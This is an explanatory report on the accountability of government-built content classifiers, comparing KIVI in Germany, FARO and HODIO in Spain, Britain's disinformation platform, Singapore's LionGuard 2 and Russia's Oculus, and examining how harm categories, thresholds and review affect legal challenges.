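# Accountability when governments build and run their own AI content safety classifiers

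## What a government content classifier is and which law applies to it

A government content classifier is software that a public body builds, commissions or operates to find harmful material in what people write, post or upload. Classifiers generally score each piece of content on several categories, such as hate or violence, and social media companies have run their own for years. With a state classifier, a public body has chosen the harm categories, which are the descriptions of harmful content that engineers train or program the software to find. Ministries, media regulators and police forces now use such software for purposes ranging from keeping a government chatbot polite to blocking websites. Accountability here means that somebody has to explain and justify what the software flags and what officials do in response, and that a person wrongly affected can get the result changed.

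### From a post to a flag

Engineers usually build a classifier from examples. They collect content that people have labelled, train a statistical model on it, and test the model on content it has never processed. *Flagging extremist content online* (2018), by Faculty, the London company that built a classifier for the British government, describes the output as the probability that an item belongs to the harm category. Somebody then has to choose a threshold, and the classifier flags any item that scores above it as probably belonging to the category. A video that scores 0.6 gets a flag if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7.

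*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent and more complex system, a text classifier built at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. An OpenAI model first turns the text into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. A small network then converts that list into scores for six harm categories, each at two levels of severity. For hate, the lower level covers discriminatory statements and the higher one hate speech, and the score for the higher level can never exceed the score for the lower. A separate output rates the text as safe or unsafe, and in about 4% of examples it disagreed with the category scores. The team kept this output because it improved overall performance and developers often want only a single verdict. That choice is sensible for a chatbot filter, but it would be awkward for an authority that has to tell someone which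 rule a post broke.

Four terms help describe how well a classifier works. A false positive is an item that the classifier flags but that does not belong to the category it is built to detect. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category. Recall is the share of items in the category that the classifier flags. The base rate is the share of all scanned content that belongs to the category. When the base rate is very low, even a small error rate on innocent content can produce more false positives than correct flags.

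Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives, but it also lowers recall. The threshold is therefore a policy choice, even when an engineer sets it. Faculty chose to miss some propaganda to keep false alarms rare, reasoning that false alarms on a busy site would otherwise overwhelm the reviewers and discredit the tool. Another client using the same software could have chosen differently.

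### Four uses

A government can use the same classifier scores in four different ways, and the legal stakes depend more on how it uses them than on the software.

The mildest use is filtering the government's own chatbots. LionGuard 2 can screen both the user's question and the chatbot's answer. GovTech's *Sentinel* describes a platform that puts such filters around AI services for citizens. GovTech limits access to public officers and government applications, and each application can adjust the thresholds. Here the state decides what its own software will discuss. If a filter blocks someone's question, they don't get an answer, which can matter if they asked about benefits or medical care, but they can still speak everywhere else.

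Spain's Observatory on Racism and Xenophobia (OBERAXE), a government body, measures speech with a system called FARO, which counts hateful messages on five social media platforms. OBERAXE's *Nota metodológica Sistema FARO* (2025) divides these messages into two layers. The narrow layer covers hate speech that may be illegal or may break a platform's own rules. The wide layer covers discriminatory messages that OBERAXE accepts are legal and may be protected as free expression, including support for anti-immigration policies that in its view violate human rights. In July 2026 the system counted 57,406 items across the two layers, according to a bulletin from La Moncloa (2026), the Spanish prime minister's office. Counting a post does not remove it, but citizens might reasonably want the state to explain why it catalogues lawful political opinion.

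FARO also serves the third use, referring content to platforms or police. In a referral, a public body asks a platform to review content, but the request does not legally oblige the platform to remove it. OBERAXE planned to sample 3,500 items from the narrow layer in 2025, have staff review each one, and ask the platforms to take down those that qualified. Staff first report a post as any user would. If it is still up after a week, they report it again through a priority channel that platforms reserve for expert institutions. Since 2023 OBERAXE has also sent possible hate crimes to prosecutors. In Germany, the Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia's *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech* describes a similar tool called KIVI. Its flags go to trained staff and, if the staff confirm the suspicion, to the authority's lawyers.

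At the far end, a government issues a removal order, a legally binding instruction to take content down or block it. Some states can block content themselves without issuing one. The Bell's *AI-powered internet censorship* reports that the system of Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, searches for prohibited content, and that tender documents imply it can also sort that content by whether the author's opinion is positive, neutral or negative. The agency once had to tell telecom operators which sites to block, but since equipment upgrades it can block them directly.

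A law that makes companies build the filter is a separate case. Britain's Online Safety Act is an example. It requires services to take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, as the communications regulator Ofcom explains in *Legal framework, impact assessment and glossary*. Ofcom recommends what those measures should be. In decisions published on 16 November 2026, its *Online Safety* (2026) recommends that certain services use technology able to detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images, and that services match uploads against digital fingerprints of known terrorist material. The company runs the software and decides what to remove.

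The distinction between state and company classifiers is less clear when the regulator can choose the technology. Ofcom's *Technology Notices* (2024) describes a power, under section 121 of the Act, to make a provider use a specific accredited technology against terrorist or child abuse content. A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety* adds that a notice can instead require a provider to use its best endeavours to develop or source technology against child abuse content. *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), which the government published in September, sets the accuracy standards for such tools. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025), which summarises a discussion among the initiative's members, warns that governments could also exert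 less visible influence by supplying standards that end up encoded in platforms' tools. In all these cases a company still operates the software, so it is not a state classifier in the sense used here. But if an upload is blocked under a notice, the person who posted it could reasonably ask whether the company or the government made the decision.

### What changes when the state is the author

Under American law, a platform that deletes rude but lawful posts is largely exercising its own rights. Nahmias and Perel (2021) explain in *The Oversight of Content Moderation by AI* that interference with a platform's editorial discretion counts as a violation of its First Amendment rights. A ministry cannot invoke such a right against a speaker. When it takes down a post, it restricts someone else's right and must justify the restriction under the constitution or a human rights treaty. It must also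 follow administrative law, which governs how public authorities make decisions. Legislatures can impose comparable duties on platforms, but only to the extent set out in statute. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms to give reasons for removals.

A state that runs its own classifier also concentrates functions that criminal law normally separates. Normally a legislature defines an offence, police look for it and a court decides the case, but here one public body can write the working definition, find the content and start enforcement. OBERAXE sets the criteria by which FARO sorts messages, reviews the sample and requests removals. The Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia commissioned KIVI, checks its flags and takes legal action, though German legislation defines the underlying violations. Combining these functions is not sinister in itself, and tax offices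 also both detect unpaid tax and assess what is owed. But an error in the definition can lead to enforcement without review by anyone who interprets the rule differently.

Lawyers have a fairly old set of tools for this, most of them older than computers.

A public body needs legal authority, normally from a statute, before it interferes with people's rights. That authority has to fit the use. For example, a power to publish statistics on hate speech does not allow the body to block that speech.

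Harm categories can be challenged as vague, meaning so unclear that people cannot tell what they forbid, which leaves officials free to decide case by case. Foo and Khoo's *LionGuard* (2024) describes the first version of Singapore's classifier, which had a "toxic" category for content that is rude, disrespectful or profane. That is a good instruction for a government chatbot, but in a court that takes free speech seriously, it would be very hard to defend as a ground for removing a citizen's post.

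Proportionality requires that a restriction serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary to achieve it. European courts apply it to limits on speech, and American courts ask related questions under other names. It is directly relevant to where a government sets its classifier's threshold for flagging content, since a lower threshold catches more harmful content but also flags more innocent speakers.

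A duty to give reasons obliges the authority to explain its decision well enough for the person affected to challenge it, which a classifier score such as "Hate: 0.81" does not do. The right to a fair hearing also entitles that person to notice of the case, a chance to answer it and a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome. Nahmias and Perel criticise the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a proposed American law on companies' automated systems, because it gave individuals neither notice nor a right to be heard. In many legal systems, people can claim both against a public body without a special AI law, at least once a decision affects their rights.

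In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, fairly and within its powers. The judge does not usually decide afresh whether a post was hateful, so a speaker can win on procedure and the authority can then reach the same decision by a proper process.

Data protection law covers the collection and use of information about identifiable people, including most posts with an account name attached. It applies to companies as well as governments. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires impact assessments for risky processing, but Nahmias and Perel point out that the organisation assesses itself and need not publish any of the results.

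In Britain, freedom of information law applies to public authorities but not to social media companies. In the First-tier Tribunal case *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor*, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had to defend its refusal to release reports by its Extremism Analysis Unit. The tribunal allowed it to withhold the remaining material under the national security exemption. The law therefore binds the government, but it can yield very little information about extremism, the field where state classifiers began.

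### The 2018 Home Office classifier and its successors

On 13 February 2018 the Home Office announced a tool that detected Islamic State propaganda videos. ASI Data Science, now named Faculty, had built it with £600,000 of public money, according to Channel 4's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*. One of the builders told Channel 4 that the team had deliberately concentrated on official or quasi-official releases from Islamic State's own media agencies, which the Home Office regarded as the priority.

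The tool's stated purpose was to help small platforms. The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* reported that the group's supporters had used more than 400 platforms in 2017, many of which lacked the means to build detection software. It named Vimeo, Telegra.ph and pCloud among the companies the Home Office wanted to support. Any platform could add the tool to its upload process to stop a video before it appeared. The government had no plans to compel platforms to use it, though the Home Secretary reportedly would not rule that out.

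Faculty, which built the classifier, later described another purpose in *Lesson 01*. The large companies had told ministers that automatic detection was impossible, and officials wanted a working model to show otherwise. YouTube's engineers had set a limit of five innocent videos flagged in every 100,000, and the team aimed to meet it. The model used only the video files and no information about users, partly to show what a government could do with minimal data and partly to avoid privacy problems.

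techUK's *Stopping the spread of online Daesh propaganda* (2022), a case study supplied by Faculty, reports that all the major video platforms later adopted their own models and that law enforcement had become the main user of Faculty's. By then, the company had extended its model to cover al-Qaeda and to analyse audio, images and text. Faculty credits its tool with prompting the platforms' change, and it may have helped, but the Home Office had acknowledged at the tool's launch that many of the major companies already had their own detection technology.

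The evidence that small platforms received the classifier is weak. Faculty writes that the Home Office made the service free to a host of them. But in January 2023, *How terrorists are capitalising on the cost of AI* (Drew, 2023) described a new partnership to offer them the models for free, with agreements on delivery still to be secured. Drew was in a position to know, having worked on the project at the Home Office before joining Faculty. The partner was the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit founded by large technology companies. GIFCT's report on 2025 lists four key tools, none of them a classifier (GIFCT, 2026). The offer may still exist less prominently, but the police seem to have become the steadiest users of a tool meant for small platforms.

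Later governments mostly kept the software for themselves. The German media authority commissioned a feasibility study in 2019 and was developing KIVI a year later. Russia launched Oculus, a system for images and video, in February 2023. Meduza's *Russian authorities announce launch of Oculus* (2023) lists extremism, calls for illegal assemblies and "LGBT propaganda" among its targets. Singapore's first LionGuard followed in 2024 and Spain's FARO in 2025. In March 2026 the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced another tool, HODIO, to measure hate on each platform. The Spanish Eye's *Pedro Sanchez unveils plan to track hate and polarisation online* (2026) reports that he said the tool's evidence could later support sanctions against platforms that fail to act. In June the government was still conducting feasibility studies and looking for people to design HODIO, according to Europa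 Press' *El Gobierno realiza estudios de viabilidad y busca talento para el diseño* (2026).

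## Government systems in use: Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Russia

The public record on these systems is uneven. Details of the German system come from answers to a state parliament, a research paper describes Singapore's, and accounts of the Russian systems depend on press reports and tender documents. This makes a fair comparison difficult, but each system can be traced part of the way from the order for the software to what officials do with its output.

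### KIVI in Germany

Germany's federal states regulate the media, and all 14 of their media authorities now use KIVI, an AI tool that scans online content. The Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia ordered it from Condat AG, a Berlin software company, which started work in 2020 and had a prototype running within half a year. The authority then extended KIVI one platform at a time, from Twitter and YouTube to Telegram and the Russian network VK. It now scans more than 10,000 public profiles and websites a day.

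The authority's own description leaves out most of the engineering. On 30 June 2026, two members of the Thuringian state parliament from the AfD, a far-right party, asked about it and complained that an earlier answer had not named the subcontractors or the cloud providers. The state chancellery replied on 19 August, and its answers appear in Thüringer Landtag's *Thüringer Landesmedienanstalt und Nutzung von KIVI* (2026).

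KIVI uses keywords to search public posts and websites, but not closed groups, for possible violations. The results go to Amazon Web Services servers in Dublin for analysis, and Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service, analyzes the images. Before an employee opens an item, KIVI shows its probable category, such as hate speech, pornography or depictions of violence. Employees can blur disturbing material before viewing it.

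The keyword list matters at least as much as the model, because a post that contains none of the terms may never be analysed. The AfD members asked whether KIVI uses whitelists, blacklists or priority lists, what criteria officials use to edit them, and how the choice stays politically neutral. The chancellery answered that KIVI searches with keywords and that the law requires the media authority to be neutral and independent of the state. German media authorities are separate from ministries, which offers some assurance of neutrality, but the chancellery did not say which words are on the list or who adds them.

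Staff check every item that KIVI flags. According to the chancellery, the software makes no legal assessment, and its findings never automatically trigger an official decision or a transfer of information. Cases that staff reject go back into the tool to reduce future errors. The authorities can also train KIVI on images and text from closed cases, after unlinking the material from the account it came from.

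This feedback is useful, but it usually leaves out posts that KIVI missed, because nobody looked at them, so most corrections concern wrongly flagged posts. Training on closed cases also makes the authorities' past decisions the standard for future searches. If their lawyers interpreted the law too broadly, the software can learn that interpretation. The chancellery did not explain whether anyone would remove a case from the training data if a court later overturned the decision.

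Some of the answers on data protection were clear. External or American-linked services do process sensitive data such as political opinions, and the Thuringian media authority reported that it had assessed this. Personal data can also leave the EU, mainly under a European Commission decision that American companies in a transatlantic privacy scheme protect data adequately. But the chancellery did not address the members' question about whether the US CLOUD Act applies, a law that lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. It also did not say whether KIVI respects robots.txt, the file in which website owners tell automated visitors what to leave alone. Instead, it said the legal basis for scanning is the authorities' duty to act against prohibited content, including incitement to hatred and the symbols of unconstitutional organisations.

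The other media authorities, contractors and law enforcement agencies can have access to the Thuringian authority's KIVI data. The chancellery confirmed that the media authorities are joint controllers, who share legal responsibility for the data. When the members asked which body answers to the people affected, the chancellery referred them to a privacy notice. Under the GDPR, those people can assert their rights against any of the joint controllers, but they first have to know that a search picked them up.

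In January 2026 the North Rhine-Westphalian authority's media commission decided to put further development of KIVI out to tender, according to Landesanstalt für Medien NRW's *Beschluss der 42. Sitzung der Medienkommission* (2026). The published resolution is a single sentence and sets no requirements for accuracy or disclosure, though the tender documents might.

### FARO in Spain

Spain's observatory OBERAXE monitored online hate for years before it had any AI. It began in 2020 by tracking abuse of Asian people during the pandemic, then expanded to daily monitoring of racist, xenophobic, Islamophobic, antisemitic and anti-Roma content. In 2022 its staff started using ALERTODIO, an application to log what they found and how the platforms responded.

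FARO's AI began as MOOD, a tool for monitoring hate around football competitions that belonged to LaLiga, which runs Spain's top professional divisions. Under an agreement of October 2024, LaLiga passed the tool to the Ministry of Inclusion, to which OBERAXE belongs, and the company Séntisis Intelligence adapted it. FARO launched in March 2025. According to the ministry's *El Oberaxe incorpora la inteligencia artificial para combatir el discurso de odio* (2025), LaLiga's brand director expected at the launch that the system would also help the league decide on its own campaigns. Monitoring abuse around football is rather narrow preparation for judging arguments about immigration, so a lot depended on how well Séntisis adapted the tool.

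OBERAXE's *Nota metodológica del Sistema FARO* (2025) describes how FARO works. The system connects to the official data interfaces of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, either directly or through authorised providers, and searches for keywords, combinations of terms, and particular channels and profiles. Séntisis' language software then filters the results with AI techniques and more than 100,000 semantic rules, which are instructions about what words mean in combination. A model with over 100 categories classifies messages by, among other things, the group attacked, the event that prompted the message and whether the tone is openly aggressive, discriminatory without insults, or ironic. In March 2025 the system worked mainly on text, and OBERAXE was trying to extend it to images, video and audio.

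With explicit rules, unlike a purely statistical model, an engineer can in principle show which rule caught a message. But Séntisis owns the technology, and no judge or complainant is going to read all 100,000 rules.

OBERAXE's staff also keep adjusting the system. They add new expressions, change the internal rules and add profiles for FARO to follow, so FARO monitors some accounts more closely because an official chose them. These changes are reasonable, since hateful slang changes quickly and a few accounts may spread a great deal of it. But the owners of the chosen accounts would presumably want to know that they are on the list.

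People review only a small sample, planned at 3,500 items for 2025, or about 290 a month, all from the narrow layer. One team member analyses each item and a supervisor checks the analysis. Their work also trains the software. OBERAXE identified more than 845,000 pieces of hateful content in 2025, according to La Moncloa's *The Government announces new measures to combat hate in the digital environment* (2026). If the sample stayed at its planned size, people checked about one item in 240. Platforms receive requests only about reviewed items, so an unreviewed mistake should not lead to a post being removed, but unreviewed items make up nearly all of the statistics.

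Politicians use those statistics. In *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno en la inauguración*, Sánchez (2026) repeated the figure of 845,000 and told critics who feared censorship that the messages were not uncomfortable opinions but ones that, for example, compare people to plagues or celebrate assaults on women. But the figure appears to be FARO's count of detected messages, which includes the wide layer, and by OBERAXE's definition that layer can contain lawful opinion. Hatred of women was not among the motives that FARO was set up to detect.

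*La monitorización del OBERAXE logra con las plataformas un nuevo hito* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Inclusion, says that OBERAXE *reported* 28,978 hateful messages to platforms in December 2025, the lowest figure of the year. That is eight times the sample planned for the whole of 2025. OBERAXE had allowed for a larger sample, but probably not one this large. The number looks much more like a count of detected messages, since Sánchez gave a rate of over 1,300 a day for the latest quarter, or about 40,000 a month. If so, the removal rate of more than 62% that the ministry celebrated probably applies to a few hundred messages.

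The term "removed" is also used fairly loosely. ALERTODIO records whether a post disappeared within 24 hours, 48 hours or a week, or only after OBERAXE had used its priority channel. Posts that users deleted themselves count too. One definition in the method note includes posts that the platform left up but made less visible.

The figures on tone also need care. In June 2026 OBERAXE's Tomás Fernández put the share of messages with openly aggressive language at 93%, in laSexta's *Tomás Fernández, de OBERAXE, sobre los mensajes de odio* (2026). In the last bulletin before FARO, the share was a little over half. People may have become much more aggressive in 16 months, but it seems at least as likely that software finds insults more easily than irony or polite discrimination, in which case part of the increase comes from the tool.

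### HODIO, the planned ranking

HODIO, short for the Spanish for "footprint of hate and polarisation", is meant to turn measurements of this kind into a public comparison of platforms. Sánchez announced it on 11 March 2026, exactly a year after OBERAXE presented FARO. OBERAXE will run the tool, which combines quantitative analysis with expert review, and the government will publish results for each network every six months. TrendWatching's *Spain launches a tool to measure the ‘hate footprint’* lists the same five platforms that FARO covers.

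Sánchez compared HODIO to a carbon footprint. The comparison is a bit generous, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same whoever emits it, whereas a hate score depends on what counts as hate, how much of each platform the tool can search, and what the government divides the total by. A platform with twice as many users will probably host more hateful posts even if each user sees fewer of them.

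OBERAXE acknowledges the second problem in its method note for FARO, where it warns that the share of messages detected on each network is not uniform because the searches depend on what each platform's data interface allows. A ranking based on these counts would partly reflect how easy each platform is to search, and it could reward a company for closing its interface to outsiders.

Neither the government's announcement nor the prime minister's speech gives a formula. Sánchez promised that HODIO would use recognised academic criteria and measure both how much hate platforms host and how far they amplify it. Thykjaer also reports, in *Spain to launch new tool to measure hate on social media*, that HODIO is meant to assess the role of algorithms. That role is the hardest part to measure from outside, because researchers can collect public posts but the platforms hold the records of which posts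 they showed to which users.

OBERAXE's *Manifestación de interés de la entidad de acogida*, a 2026 call for a researcher, suggests that it was still looking for a method. The researcher must have a doctorate and would study the prevalence, spread and amplification of hate speech on social networks in Spain. The call doesn't mention HODIO, but its subject is almost the same. The first deliverable is a report defining the concepts and the method, and an opening presentation must cover the limits on access to platform data. If this work is meant for HODIO, the prime minister announced the ranking before his officials had worked out how to produce it. Europa Press' account from June also supports this. Feasibility studies were still going on then, and there was no working tool and so no ranking.

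Who runs HODIO matters because Sánchez wants the results to have consequences. He presented HODIO as the second of five measures for social media. His government also wants a new offence of algorithmic amplification, and criminal liability for platform executives who fail to take down illegal content. In the same speech he accepted that hate belongs to no single ideology, but described its use in today's Spain as totally asymmetric and the main electoral asset of some. OBERAXE is part of a ministry in his government, under the State Secretariat for Migration, and lacks the formal distance from government that German media authorities have. A platform or party that disliked its score could cite that speech as evidence of bias, even if the analysts had worked impartially.

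Thykjaer, reporting on the launch, also says the European Commission had recently warned member states that national measures to control social media should not go beyond the common EU framework, especially the Digital Services Act. The warning was general and did not concern HODIO itself. Publishing a score would probably not conflict with the Act, since anyone may publish research about a platform. National penalties based on the score would be much more open to challenge.

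### Britain's Counter Disinformation Data Platform

Britain's platform covers a vaguer subject than hate or terrorist propaganda. *Counter-Disinformation Data Platform* (2023), a privacy notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers both disinformation, which is deliberately created to cause harm, and misinformation, which is merely incorrect. The culture department began the platform as a prototype, and DSIT took it over. Analysts use it to search public social media content for false narratives, behaviour that amplifies them and attempts to artificially manipulate online debate.

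The notice gives no categories, scores or thresholds, so it is unclear how much of the judgement about what counts as disinformation is automated. If the platform only groups and counts similar posts, the officials who read them decide what is disinformation. If it scores posts as false or manipulative, it is a state classifier in the full sense, and someone in government has had to define a false narrative in writing.

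Outside contractors help DSIT develop the platform, and Microsoft and Amazon Web Services process data for it. DSIT may share its analysis with other departments, generally in aggregate. It rules out automated decisions and profiling.

As a junior technology minister, Clark told Parliament in a written answer, *Internet* (2025), that the platform's remit is risks to national security and public safety, and that ministers set this remit. She also denied that DSIT uses the platform to restrict freedom of expression. Neither her answer nor the privacy notice rules out an official noticing a post on the platform and referring it to a social media company. A person would make that decision and the company could refuse, so a minister could honestly maintain that the platform itself restricts nobody.

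The notice is slightly inconsistent about personal data. DSIT says the platform is unlikely to collect any, but acknowledges that the posts it reviews may include names, usernames and political opinions. DSIT usually keeps personal data for no more than three months, but in exceptional cases for up to two years. People can ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected or object to the processing. Few will use these rights, because most have no reason to suspect that a government analyst has read their posts.

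DSIT last updated the notice in May 2024, when it still called the platform a prototype. By March 2025, Clark was describing a tool that officials used in their work.

### LionGuard 2 in Singapore

Singapore has published far more about LionGuard 2, its chatbot filter, although its errors have milder consequences. GovTech developed the filter with researchers from the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Commercial filters often perform poorly on Singlish, the local English that borrows from Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

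Tan and colleagues trained the classifier on 26,207 texts. About 20,000 were comments from Singaporean forums and Reddit communities. Another 2,100 were local comments that an OpenAI model had rewritten as chatbot questions, and the rest came from public English datasets. The local comments mattered most to the classifier's performance. A version trained only on the public English data did far worse.

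AI models also did the labelling. The team compared six models with six human annotators and kept the three whose labels best matched the humans', one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three then labelled every text, and the team discarded any text on which they disagreed, because this worked better than a majority vote. This produced a cleaner training set but probably removed the borderline texts, which are the ones that test a definition of harm. GovTech also relied on three American models to apply its harm categories to particular sentences.

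Insults and physical violence are not graded by severity, unlike the other four categories. For misconduct, the upper level is illegal behaviour and the lower level is behaviour that is "not socially acceptable", which is a broad standard.

The category scores and the separate safe-or-unsafe output can disagree much more often than the overall rate of 4%. On one Singlish test set, that output marked about 10% of the texts unsafe even though none of their category scores had reached the threshold.

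LionGuard 2 runs on AI Guardian, a GovTech platform from which public-sector developers can add safety filters to their applications. It works on an ordinary processor, and its makers can retrain it in under two minutes, so the rules can change often and without notice. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot refused a question in March needs to know which version was running then. The filter acts before a question reaches the chatbot or a reply reaches the user, so in ordinary use there is no time for a person to check. Tan and colleagues recommend adding human oversight where the stakes are high.

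LionGuard 2's developers have also published the classifier's weights, the numbers that determine how it scores a text, for research and public-interest use. Outsiders can therefore test it on their own sentences without asking the government for anything, although they need access to OpenAI's embedding model, which first turns the text into numbers. The developers have not released the full training data, for privacy and copyright reasons. Anyone may download the weights for the permitted purposes, but only internal government applications may use the live service. Thian, in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, therefore goes too far in describing LionGuard 2 as an open-source service for any text-based AI system.

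GovTech's classifier depends on OpenAI's embedding model, so GovTech might have to retrain and retest the classifier if OpenAI changed the model. KIVI's use of Amazon Rekognition carries a similar risk, because an update by Amazon could change what a public authority flags without any official deciding to change it.

### Oculus and its successors in Russia

The evidence on Russia is more limited. Press reports describe what Oculus is meant to find in images and video. The Bell reported, based on tender documents, that a wider search system may sort content by the author's attitude. Such documents are good evidence of what an agency wanted to buy but weaker evidence of what it received.

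The connection to blocking is better supported, because the agency that searches for prohibited content can also block it. Making Oculus more accurate would not make this system fairer, because a version that identified every call for an unauthorised protest without error would suppress more peaceful political speech than a less accurate one.

The systems compare as follows.

| System | Who ordered and built it | What it scans | How it sorts content | What people do and where the output goes |
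|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIVI (Germany) | North Rhine-Westphalia's media authority; Condat | Over 10,000 public profiles and websites a day | Keyword search, violation categories, Amazon Rekognition for images | Staff review every flag; confirmed cases go to lawyers, and law enforcement can have access |
| FARO (Spain) | OBERAXE; Séntisis, from a LaLiga tool | Public content on five platforms, mainly text | Over 100,000 semantic rules and 100 categories | Staff review a monthly sample; output goes to public statistics, platforms and prosecutors |
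| HODIO (Spain, planned) | The Spanish government, with OBERAXE running it | The same five platforms | Quantitative analysis of the presence and amplification of hate; no formula in the announcement | Experts review the analysis; the government publishes results every six months |
| Counter Disinformation Data Platform (UK) | The culture department, then DSIT, with contractors | Public social media content | Searches for narratives and signs of manipulation | Analysts interpret the results and may share them with other departments |
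| LionGuard 2 (Singapore) | GovTech, with university researchers | Questions to government chatbots and their replies | OpenAI embeddings, six harm categories and a safe-or-unsafe output | The filter acts at once; its makers advise human oversight where stakes are high |
| Oculus and later systems (Russia) | Roskomnadzor | Images and video, later a wider range of online content | Searches for prohibited subjects, possibly also for the author's attitude | Roskomnadzor can block sites directly |

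## How a legal rule becomes a category the machine applies

Software cannot apply a statute as it stands. Before any of these systems can flag a post, people have to describe the harm the legal rule covers, write instructions for sorting examples, train a model or write a set of rules, and choose the score above which a post counts as harmful. Legislatures vote on the legal rule, but officials and contractors make most of the later decisions, often without thinking of them as lawmaking.

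### From the statute to the threshold

Suppose someone in Spain posts that the government should deport everyone who arrives by boat, whatever their claim to asylum. Article 510 of the Spanish Criminal Code punishes people who publicly promote or incite hatred, hostility, discrimination or violence against a group for reasons such as race, religion or national origin. A judge would probably ask who wrote the post, what they wanted to achieve and what readers were likely to do. The judge would likely acquit, since people argue for harsh immigration policies all the time.

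A classifier needs a test that it can run on the text alone, so somebody first writes a category description. For FARO, OBERAXE took its general definition of hate speech from a recommendation by the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission. The recommendation is not binding, and it also covers insults and negative stereotypes. OBERAXE narrowed the definition for its strict category. A message has to refer directly to people in a listed group and attack them for their origin, religion or a similar characteristic, and it has to be potentially illegal or against the platform's own rules. Part of the state's definition therefore comes from companies such as Meta and TikTok. If one of them relaxes its rules, the category shrinks without a decision by any Spanish official.

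The labelling guide comes next and tells people how to sort individual examples. FARO's scheme has six types of content, including inciting the expulsion of a group. The post about boats fits that type rather well, but labellers need to know whether it is an attack on people because of where they come from or an opinion about asylum policy. OBERAXE's public method note doesn't answer that question. It does settle some others that a legislator might have wanted to debate. For example, the heading for hateful messages prompted by street crime covers robberies and assaults that the poster attributes to immigrants, whether the attribution is true or false.

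People or machines then apply the guide. In Singapore, three AI models labelled the training texts for LionGuard 2. In a rule-based system such as FARO, engineers write the guide's meaning directly into the software, and each semantic rule is a small decision about what words mean together.

A statistical model picks up whatever patterns separate the labelled examples, so it can apply rules that nobody wrote into the guide. If most of the anti-Muslim examples mention mosques, a complaint about parking near a mosque may get a higher score than it should. Engineers may not notice until they test for it.

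The last step is to set the threshold, the score at which the classifier flags a post. An engineer can't work out from Article 510 or a labelling guide whether it should be 0.6 or 0.7. Someone picks the number after looking at test results, and that choice determines which borderline posts an official sees.

A classifier's category tends to omit parts of the legal rule it is based on, especially those about the speaker's state of mind. Many speech offences require intent or knowledge, and the text of a post is often poor evidence of either. Someone who quotes a slur to condemn it uses the same word as someone who means it. Labellers with a careful guide can look for quotation and irony, but they can't see the speaker's earlier posts or the surrounding conversation unless the system collects those too.

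Like a classifier, a police officer who decides which complaints to pursue interprets the law without a vote. A classifier applies one interpretation to a huge number of posts, so a mistake affects more cases. But it can also leave behind a guide, a set of labels and a number, which a court could examine much more easily than an officer's hunch if the authority kept them.

### What FARO counts

FARO's headline figure is the number of "detected messages", which OBERAXE defines as the narrow layer (the strict category described above) plus a wide layer of messages that it accepts are legal. A message can fall in the wide layer because it does not clearly identify a group, because its wording leaves the motive ambiguous, or because it feeds hostility without being serious enough to break a law or a platform's rules. The wide layer also includes praise of Nazism, false or misleading claims that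 stigmatise migrants, support for anti-immigration policies that violate human rights, and incitement to violence or discrimination against religions, places of worship or institutions.

That last item is difficult for software to apply because it depends on whether a policy violates human rights. In 2014 two men climbed the border fences at Melilla, a Spanish city on the African coast, and Spanish officers immediately handed them back to Morocco. In *N.D. and N.T. v Spain*, a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held in 2017 that Spain had violated the men's rights. In 2020 the court's Grand Chamber held that it had not. According to the latest judgment at the time, a post supporting such returns backed a policy that violated human rights if it was written in 2018, but not if it was written in 2021. The example is relevant to FARO, which has a heading for messages prompted by people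 crossing these fences. Judges in Strasbourg can disagree about whether a policy violates human rights, so a contractor's rules will not settle the matter.

A ministry responsible for integration has good reason to count lawful hostility, because it wants to know whether prejudice is rising and prejudice often stays within the law. Researchers also routinely count lawful speech. The problem is publishing the total without a breakdown. OBERAXE's dashboard shows how many messages FARO detected, how many of them staff reported and how many disappeared, with charts of the groups attacked, the events behind the messages, and their content and tone. None of the charts listed in the method note separates lawful messages from the rest, so readers can't tell how many of the several hundred thousand detected messages OBERAXE itself considers lawful.

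### Two Indian cases on vague categories

In *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (2015), India's Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" or "menacing" messages online. The part of its reasoning most relevant to classifiers, extracted on the digital rights law database CYRILLA, compares two English prosecutions under similar wording. In one, magistrates and two High Court judges would have acquitted a man whom the House of Lords then found guilty. In the other, the Crown Court would have convicted a man whom the High Court acquitted. The Supreme Court reasoned that if trained judges could reach opposite conclusions on the same facts, the words gave people "no manageable standard".

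Engineers already collect evidence about whether a category is clear when they measure how often labellers agree. They often discard the disputed texts, as the LionGuard 2 team did, but those texts would be some of the most useful evidence for a court. High agreement wouldn't prove that the category is clear to speakers, because labellers work from a guide that speakers usually don't have.

The Indian case is directly relevant to content classifiers because it concerned online speech, but violating section 66A was punishable by prison. A court may well tolerate looser wording in a category that only helps staff choose what to read.

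The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and a magazine association brought the more recent case, which challenged the government's April 2023 amendment to its internet rules. The amendment required platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host anything about the central government's business that a government fact-check unit identified as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that left such a post up could lose its safe harbour, its protection from liability for what users post. The rule did not mention a classifier, but it raised a similar problem because the government both chose the category and decided what belonged in it.

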